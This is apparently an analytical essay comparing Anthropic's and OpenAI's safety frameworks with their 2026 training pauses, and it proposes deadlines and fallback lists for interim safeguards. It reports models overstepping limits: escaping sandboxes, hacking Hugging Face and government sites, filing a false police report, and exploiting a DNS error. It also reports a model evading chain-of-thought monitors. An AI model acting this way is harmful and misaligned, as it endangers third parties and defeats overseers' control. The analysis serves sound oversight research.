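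The protections were also unfinished. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon in CBRN-3. Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary and was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them. It counted 5.2% of its employees as working on security, near the bottom of the range it had expected to need. An earlier count, which may have used a different definition, was around 8%.

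Defenders of the policy can reasonably call this its best result. Anthropic bore the cost of new safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous, and customers got the model without a pause. But Anthropic itself judged that the first version of the safeguards was good enough. Its requirements had been outcome-based since 2024, so it could count preliminary controls as meeting the standard and had less need for a clause permitting substitutes.

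*Activating ASL3 protections* describes the move as proactive and says Anthropic might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy arguably left it less choice than this suggests, since doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold was enough to require the safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the February 2026 rewrite

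Nine months later, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said the basis for this finding was more subjective than it would like. It had given a similar warning about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. When it launched that model, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the day it announced the finding.

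Anthropic's security already met ASL-3, so the main extra duty would have been a written safety case, and a sabotage report contains much of the same material. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic reached the finding to avoid work.

A critic can still ask why Anthropic, when it had doubts about Opus 4.6, did not act as if the model had crossed the relevant threshold, as it had with Opus 4. Doing so would have required Anthropic to confirm that the model did not also need ASL-4 protection. The next research threshold, AI R&D-5, called for at least ASL-4 security, which the company had not yet defined. That is a possible motive, but nothing in the record shows that it affected the decision.

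Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause. It did not use its competitor clause, which would have kept the commitment in place for other cases. By its own account, no careless competitor had yet created the conditions for using that clause.

Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. If so, some of Anthropic's staff already wanted to replace the whole arrangement when the company made both spring 2025 amendments.

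### No public record of interim measures

Anthropic is not known to have said publicly that it was using the interim-measures clause. The 26 May 2026 edition of its update page reports no such use, and neither does the body of its report on the ASL-3 protections or the accompanying announcement.

Anthropic may have been silent because it never needed the clause, since its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were ready at launch. Or it may have used the clause and told only the board and the LTBT, as section 6.2 allowed. If so, it most likely used it in the weeks before the launch, when the model already existed and the company may have concluded that it needed protections that were not finished. One innocent explanation for the May amendment is an expensive temporary security measure, which would have been an interim measure even if Anthropic did not call it one.

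How much the silence counts depends on how likely Anthropic was to disclose such a use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone first thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic had used the clause. If p is that chance and d is the probability that the company would have announced it, the chance after hearing nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If d is 90%, the chance that Anthropic used the clause falls from 30% to about 4%, so the silence is good evidence that it never did. If d is 10%, the chance falls only to about 28%, and the silence is almost no evidence. Critics and defenders can both keep their original views after seeing the same empty record.

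The case for a high d rests on Anthropic's 2024 report of a three-day delay that no outsider could have discovered. A company that volunteers something so small might also be expected to disclose that it had used a substitute for a security standard. Anthropic's promise of periodic updates on problems with the policy also supports a high d.

However, the 2024 disclosure was about tests, accompanied a policy that fixed most of the problems, and revealed nothing useful to an attacker. Announcing that model weights were under temporary protection could have helped thieves time an attack. Anthropic would have had a legitimate reason to delay that announcement, but much less reason to withhold it permanently. The update page contains no later review like the one from October 2024, which may mean that there was nothing to report or that the company stopped reporting in that form.

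### The pauses of summer 2026

In July, a few months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

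No written pause rule is known to have required these pauses. Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do, but the pauses followed something models had done. A rule based on pre-release testing might also have missed the problem, since Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this kind of misalignment, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside its permitted targets.

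Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to build better controls. It deployed a classifier that monitors for aggressive probing or attempts to reach the internet without permission. According to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training, because a model rewarded for success might otherwise learn to evade the classifier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but that some high-risk environments were still awaiting a manual review or a better classifier.

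Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that Anthropic began moving many employees, including around 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, well before the pauses. The company said this work took priority over research where necessary.

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treated the halt to cyber evaluations as relatively minor and the training pause as more significant, because it was plausibly much more expensive. The training pause still seemed smaller to the commentator than a similar two-week pause at OpenAI. The commentary also argued that blocking a model's attempts is not enough, and that the classifier helps only if a person properly investigates each alert.

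The summer pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' view, that a company will stop only if a rule leaves it no choice. They also support Karnofsky's claim that companies can act responsibly without a binding promise. But Anthropic had self-interested reasons to stop. A company whose models attack other people's systems faces angry partners, possible lawsuits and regulators, so continuing unchanged might have hurt it more than pausing. The pauses are little evidence of whether Anthropic would stop in the harder case, where a model appears to behave well and would earn a great deal but lacks a required safeguard.

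Anthropic gave its full account on 31 August, after most of the training had restarted, so nobody outside the company could assess the pause while it was happening. The status of the external evaluations was also unclear. Gizmodo found no date in the announcement for lifting the pause on them, while *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* reported three days later that they had resumed under new practices. The Russian report also said that Anthropic planned an independent review with METR. The review could eventually settle what happened in the incidents, but Anthropic had already decided when to restart.

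Anthropic also adopted a wider restriction in October, after a review that began in July found more incidents, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Models looking for information online had exploited software flaws, including on US government websites, and one had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report. Anthropic cut off the live internet for all internal evaluations of its agents until it was confident that it could control and track them. It set no test for when that confidence would be justified, so the restriction can last much longer than one with a fixed deadline, or end as soon as the company feels ready.

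## What OpenAI did when a model neared its halt threshold in 2026

Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed incidents that none of its written thresholds covered. OpenAI had similar incidents, but one of its models also came close to a level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for a halt, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's actions with its commitments.

### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

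In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Critics objected that OpenAI had launched it without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards protect against a model acting harmfully of its own accord, rather than a user misusing it. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

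The phrase appears in the framework's cybersecurity entry, in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI warned there that a model with both abilities might evade sandboxes and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. The next column, which lists the company's obligations, required misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and did not mention autonomy. OpenAI's interpretation is defensible, since a safeguard is presumably meant to address the risk listed beside it, and that risk arises only when a model has both abilities.

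Other parts of the framework fit the critics' reading better. The entry for long-range autonomy proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capability in any tracked area. An appendix also lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing through tests that a model lacks the necessary autonomy. On this reading, OpenAI should still produce the report for a model that lacks autonomy, and include the evidence for that in it.

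No regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether the launch complied with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate document for such laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The announcement called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach but noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The risk procedures in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model circumvents oversight. A halt to development mostly concerns unreleased models, so the *Frontier Governance Framework* probably leaves out much of the halt rule.

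### What the halt rule requires

If a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to defenders) of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

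OpenAI did not define the Critical standard, and the appendix to its Preparedness Framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found even those examples inadequate. It called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

The word "specified" also gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard down, even if OpenAI has not met it. OpenAI must still have sufficient safeguards while it develops a Critical model, but the framework does not require a halt if those safeguards fall short.

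OpenAI also did not explain what "further development" covers. It could mean only training the model in question, or it could also include testing, use by employees and work on successors. A halt has no minimum length, and OpenAI has no duty to announce one because its disclosure promises concern major deployments.

The trigger for a halt is also uncertain, because OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's 2025 rule, which treated a model as having crossed a threshold when there was doubt. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it has promised additional safeguards during development, not a halt.

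### The pauses of July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

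On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while everything else could continue under monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

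The Preparedness Framework required the resulting slowdown only indirectly, though Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as required. The framework required extra safeguards for a model that might soon be Critical, and work that lacked them had to wait. But OpenAI chose the safeguards and decided which activities met them.

OpenAI disclosed the larger pause on 18 August. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many other workloads were paused until they met the new requirements, with safety and alignment research given priority to resume. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described the halt as open-ended. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*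 quoted her as saying that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes to get there".

OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of why it stopped for those two weeks. On 18 August, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding. On 1 September, in its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said only that it paused after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

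The dates favour the second account. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was already over, it began no later than 4 August, two days before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. Early test results could still have influenced the decision to pause, but the halt rule is a poor explanation for a pause that began before OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the threshold.

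Because of the Astra finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to all Astra work. Workloads that could not meet those requirements stayed paused, so the framework deserves some credit for that part of the slowdown.

### The designation and the release

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

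OpenAI became subject to the duty to halt and declared that it had met the requirements on the same day, so the halt rule never had time to operate. OpenAI said that its safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits or attacking well-protected systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. It did not define what would count as meeting either goal, but the goals are arguably enough to satisfy the word "specified".

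OpenAI had substantial testing to do in the 25 days between suspicion and designation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then watched the model break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. Several weeks is a reasonable time for a company to spend on this work if it wants a reliable classification.

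But OpenAI continued some Astra training during those weeks, on a family of models it later classified as Critical. If a model had the ability in early September, it may well have had it in early August. A strict reader would say that OpenAI should have halted until it had published a Critical standard. OpenAI can reply that the rule applies once it has determined that a model is Critical, and that it had added safeguards in the meantime, as the framework required. The text supports OpenAI's reply, which means that a developer will never have to halt if it finishes its safeguards before its classification, and this is a serious weakness in the rule.

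OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The framework lists such trust-based access as one way to guard against malicious users, so OpenAI was using a permitted method to meet the required standard.

The table compares the main steps with the framework's text, including two later decisions.

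| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required | What OpenAI chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | No halt after an incident | The pause and its length |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Extra safeguards if it forecast Critical capability | The controls and the work they stopped |
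| Until 28 August | Held its largest reinforcement-learning run | A halt only if a model was Critical and no standard existed | The hold and the conditions for ending it |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient | Sufficient safeguards, in development and before release | The date, the evidence and the pass mark |
| From 3 September | Released Astra with restricted cyber features | Sufficient safeguards against misuse | Restricted access as the method |
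| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A review of safeguards that seemed not to work | The pause, its breadth and its length |
| Late September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release | Whether other safeguards could compensate |

### Whether the new safeguards worked as interim measures

OpenAI's August controls served the same purpose as interim measures, because they let some work continue while the company built its permanent arrangements.

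OpenAI reported encouraging test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has further filters. The company also built traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

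These results have limits. On 9 September, after the launch, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The system card also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, but the August controls relied heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which works less well on Astra.

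OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Engineers who already know how an attack unfolded have an advantage in such a test.

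A better test came on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The model gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The isolation failed even though OpenAI had described, a month earlier, new network controls designed to prevent a single compromised workload from reaching the internet.

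As interim measures, the controls helped people notice problems sooner but did not reliably prevent them. Under Anthropic's 2025 clause, the test would have been whether they gave "the same level of assurance" as the permanent safeguards. Nobody could have applied that test in August, because OpenAI's framework had no Critical standard to compare the controls with.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

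After the DNS incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI's framework did not clearly require it to stop as much work as it did. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. One could argue that a Critical model in a poorly contained environment lacks the safeguards it needs during development. That would justify stopping the affected run, but OpenAI went further and stopped all comparable training and evaluation.

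The pause did not cover products. While it lasted, OpenAI added sections to the Astra system card on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The company delayed future models but kept expanding its current line, so it probably lost little revenue immediately. Losing time to competitors was the larger setback.

OpenAI has since made stopping easier. Its Control Room system gives each research task an identifier, and the software running the model must get permission before producing output. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, and if the system fails, it blocks every request. Stopping one suspicious run now disrupts much less work than stopping all of them, which removes an excuse for letting it continue. The system may also make broad pauses rarer, because managers will have a narrower alternative.

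In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

The decision to shelve the model fits the framework more closely than the training pauses do. The standard for release covers harm from a misaligned model as well as misuse, and the model's failure to stay within authorised limits undermines one of the main arguments for release, that it reliably follows instructions. But the framework lets OpenAI address each danger with "one or more" arguments. OpenAI could have claimed that monitoring and restricted permissions made up for the model's behaviour, and its own executives would have judged that claim. It gave up a release that it might have been able to justify, which counts against the view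 that a company will always take the easiest way out of its commitments.

### The rewrite of the framework

During the August pauses, OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, which the press reported as a rewrite. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dated back to 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

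The timing resembles Anthropic's amendment of its security standard just before it launched Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI classified Astra under the existing definition of Critical and did not loosen a requirement beforehand. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical but failed to do so, which left it without a written standard when it needed one.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. The clearest sign of what it might contain is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, which says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said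 it was working on a framework to codify the practice. By the time it described Control Room, it required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out OpenAI's safeguards from research to public release.

Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's framework, development continues by default until the company finds that a model is Critical. If OpenAI added a safety-case rule, a run could not continue until someone had approved the safety case for it, and classifying a model late would no longer help the company avoid a stop. The rule could still be weak if the people who want the run also approve the safety case.

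At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers across the industry should meet a similar condition by demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model, an area where Astra had got worse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

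### Whether the rule caused the pause

On one reading, a written rule helped bring about a real pause. OpenAI tested Astra against a threshold it had published 16 months earlier, told the public within a day that the model might have crossed it, and restricted work on the model for that reason. The restrictions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored, and said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Without the framework, the company would have had no agreed level at which to raise the alarm, and employees who wanted to slow down would have had less to support their case.

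The other reading is that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, for how long and on what terms. It probably began the two-week pause before the Astra finding, restarted its largest run before the Critical designation, and judged its own safeguards sufficient. The broader September pause was not tied to any threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

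On the evidence so far, the framework explains the announcement of 7 August and the extra restrictions on Astra, but the Hugging Face and DNS incidents better explain the two pauses in training. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, though no rule required it, so an embarrassing incident can evidently be enough to prompt a pause. None of this shows what OpenAI would do if a model reached Critical capability, for example in biology, without any incident and a rival was about to release a comparable model.

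OpenAI could help settle part of the question by publishing the start date of the two-week pause. Its internal records would help more. The framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record of what the group recommended in August. The rule did little to constrain OpenAI if the group recommended a longer halt and the chief executive shortened it, but it did a lot if the group's requirements stopped executives from restarting the large run earlier. Restart conditions written down before the run was ready to meet them would also be good evidence that the rule constrained the company, especially if the run had failed them at least once.

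Outsiders may soon learn more about the safeguards than about those decisions. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for four independent assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said their access fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Its assignment does not include finding out who decided in August that training could restart.

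## Time limits and fallback measures fixed in advance

Neither OpenAI's August controls nor Anthropic's 2025 clause on interim measures had an end date or a test the measures had to pass. Two additions to the wording would supply both: a sunset deadline, which ends permission to use interim measures on a known date, and a fallback menu, which lists in advance the permitted substitutes and a test for each.

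Developers have mostly written rules about when to stop, and much less about how long they may delay stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve published frameworks and found that nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The nine elements it compared include the timing of tests but not how long a developer may rely on substitute measures.

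### How a sunset deadline would work

If interim measures had a deadline, the officers who approve them would have to finish the safeguards, stop, or defend the exception again when it passed. This would restore some of the pressure that disappears once a model is earning money under interim measures.

It would be better to start the clock when the developer can no longer rule out that its model has crossed the threshold than on the day the officers approve the measures, because the officers choose that day. Under this rule, a 90-day clock for OpenAI's Astra would have started on 7 August and run out on 5 November. If it had started with the formal classification on 1 September, OpenAI would have had until 30 November.

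A developer could still delay the start of the clock by testing slowly. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that full testing and the decision that follows "should ideally" take about a month from when a model becomes due for them. A clause could enforce this by starting the clock after 30 days even if testing is unfinished. The clock should also be tied to the missing safeguard rather than the model, or a developer could get another three months by releasing a slightly different model.

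When the time limit expires, the default has to be that the developer takes the model out of use and trains nothing stronger until the safeguard is ready. If customers already depend on the model, the developer would move them to a weaker one, and it could stop accepting new customers some weeks earlier to make that easier. Deleting the weights, as version 2.2 required in the worst case, is probably too drastic for a missed date, because executives would do almost anything to avoid that. Storing them offline would be enough in most cases.

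The officers who approved the interim measures should not be able to renew them. Within the company, the board is the natural choice to decide on renewals. Anthropic already requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, so a similar vote on renewals would not need a new approval process. A second renewal should be harder to get than the first, or impossible.

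Anthropic's newer policy also needs a time limit for temporary changes. Under version 3.4, the company should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes to the protections described in its Risk Reports do not significantly increase risk. This provision does not apply to temporary changes, and the policy does not define how long a temporary change may last.

The closest published proposals set a time limit on the pause rather than on the exception. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve future models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic exempts safety work and that, under the proposed law, a qualified agency could extend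 the wait. When a waiting period ends, the developer may proceed unless somebody intervenes, so an overworked or timid overseer who did nothing would help the developer. Under a sunset deadline on the exception, the same inaction would hold the developer back, because it must stop unless somebody renews the permission.

Anthropic's delay of its next model has a looser time limit. The company will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is good that work does not restart automatically when the date passes, but Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory.

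Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered how governments should relax an agreed limit on AI development. He recommended a fixed period, with a new organisation set up at the start to specify the conditions for continuing safely once the period is over. A company that had not yet written a standard, like OpenAI in August, could use the same idea by setting a deadline for writing one, since a deadline for meeting a standard that doesn't exist would be meaningless.

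### What the deadline is worth

In the earlier worked example, the safeguards need four months, a pause costs 50 a month and interim measures cost 2. If interim measures may last only three months, the developer must still pause for the fourth, at a cost of 50. It would therefore pay up to 50 to finish the safeguards a month sooner, whereas it would pay nothing to do so if the clause had no time limit.

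If the officers can extend the permission into a fourth month at no cost to the developer, the time limit gives it no reason to hurry. If renewal cost the developer 20, for example because the board demanded a lot of evidence, it would spend up to 20 to finish before then.

The right length depends on how costly it is to amend the policy.

| Limit on interim measures | Pause left at expiry | If amending costs 80 | If amending costs 250 |
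|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Never pauses | Never pauses |
| Three months | One month, costing 50 | Pauses for one month | Pauses for one month |
| Two months | Two months, costing 100 | Amends, never pauses | Pauses for two months |
| No interim measures allowed | Four months, costing 200 | Amends, never pauses | Pauses for four months |

When amending the policy costs 80, the three-month limit is the only rule in the table that produces any pause. Under the stricter rules, the developer rewrites the policy rather than comply. With these numbers, it does so under any limit shorter than about two and a half months. A company with little reputation to lose should therefore have a longer deadline than one that would suffer badly for breaking its word. This is awkward, because outsiders would trust the first company less.

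A long time limit may also never be reached. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient 25 days after it first suspected Critical capability, so a 90-day deadline would have made no difference.

The deadline also puts pressure on a company only if pausing hurts it. According to WPXI, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading is a poor measure of what a delay costs, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks before. If investors did reward pauses, a deadline would put less pressure on the company, but it would also have less reason to avoid pausing.

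### Rushed work and unknown timetables

A deadline could make safety work worse by making people hurry, as Anthropic's old three-month testing schedule did. Engineers with a week left might install a control that satisfies the commitment's wording and skip a better one that would take a month.

The objection is good, but it counts more heavily against a strict pause than against a deadline. Suppose that amending costs 250. A developer with no escape clause could save 200 by declaring unfinished safeguards complete on the first day. With a three-month permission, it would save only 50 by doing so when the permission expired, and its engineers would have had three months to work without that pressure. Only an open-ended clause creates less pressure, but under one the work may never be finished.

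A deadline still puts some pressure on the decision that the safeguards are complete. If the company makes that decision itself, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, it could declare the safeguards complete before they are in order to meet the deadline.

The other common objection is that nobody can promise to solve a research problem by a set date. Karnofsky thought that protecting weights from state-backed hackers might take years. For work like this, a deadline on interim measures would lead to a long pause, and the company would probably amend the policy. In the example, a three-month permission holds only if the safeguards take less than 4.6 months when amending costs 80, or less than eight months when it costs 250.

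Much of the work on safeguards is engineering, however, and companies estimate how long it will take. Anthropic publishes target dates for safety goals in its Roadmap. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier they have defined. A developer that can forecast when the danger will arrive can start on the safeguards early enough to need only a short exception. If it has no idea when the safeguards will be ready, it is asking to use substitutes indefinitely, which is a reason to be more careful about granting permission. Sunset deadlines therefore suit safeguards that a company knows how to build, but they would probably fail for the highest thresholds.

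Exceptions with time limits are routine in some other fields. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, a government may protect an industry from a surge of imports for up to four years. It may extend this to eight years in total (ten for a developing country) if the protection is still necessary and the industry is adjusting, and it must gradually loosen any measure that lasts more than a year. In the United States, an airline may fly with certain equipment broken under an approved minimum equipment list, which requires most items to be repaired within 3, 10 or 120 days. These examples show that time limits can work where an outside authority enforces them. They are weaker evidence about AI, because mechanics usually know how to repair a broken part, while AI developers may not know how to fix the safety problem that led to the exception.

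### A fallback menu for late weight security

A deadline limits how long a weak substitute can stay in place but doesn't improve it. If developers list acceptable fallback measures in advance, they decide what is good enough at a calmer time, before a delay is costing them money.

In a similar proposal, Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to decide in advance which protections they will apply at each threshold, as part of preparing for emergencies. The talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* made the related point that promising to halt if protections are not ready gives a developer a roadmap of the protections it will need as its models improve. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers tend to promise to develop protections without specifying them beforehand. Meta is a partial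 exception. In a passage that METR quotes, it promises that if it cannot mitigate a critical risk, it will stop development and apply measures already listed in its framework.

A developer would have to apply all three measures below if its model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard before the developer had met it. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Test | Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
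| Isolated network: the weights stay on a single-purpose network with no outside connection | Attackers fail to move a decoy file out in five days, starting from a stolen employee account; the developer's strongest models also fail from inside | Gives this as an example, if the network meets the ASL-3 Standard; no separate test |
| No external deployment: only staff on a named list may use the model | Weekly checks of the access logs find no use by anyone else | Not among its interim security measures |
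| No larger training run: no new run passes 80% of the model's computing | An automatic meter stops the run at the limit, measured in effective compute or raw computing, whichever comes first | Already a firm rule, at 100% of effective compute |

The first test has a precedent at OpenAI, which now trains its frontier models in a cluster cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. A weight-security test must also cover people trying to break in, so the attackers in the menu start with a stolen account.

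External deployment is on the list because a company that serves many customers usually needs copies of the weights on many connected machines, which defeats the purpose of an isolated network. The developer would therefore earn nothing from the model, and the fallback would be close to a pause in which staff could still study the model and test safeguards on it.

The third measure changes version 2.2 least, but it makes the existing rule harder to evade. Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept and said it might replace the concept. Under an effective-compute limit, a company could train for longer by lowering its estimate of the gains from better algorithms. Raw computing is easier to count but misses those gains, so the menu uses both and leaves a margin. The third measure would also settle whether an interim security measure lifts the training pause, because the ban on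 larger runs would be one of the interim measures.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy introduced its examples of interim deployment measures with "might include" and described its isolated network as "an example", so the officers could choose something else. For the full ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the same policy required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. It did not require this for the quicker interim measures, which need it more because they have had less testing.

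### Lists that go out of date

A list of measures written a year early may be wrong by the time the developer needs it. Anthropic used to define future safety levels by listing the controls each one required. In version 3.4, it called this approach "overly rigid" and said it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers it should consider. Anthropic has more practical experience with such lists than its critics do, and Karnofsky's worry that the ASL-3 standard drew attention away from less glamorous security work also supports its view.

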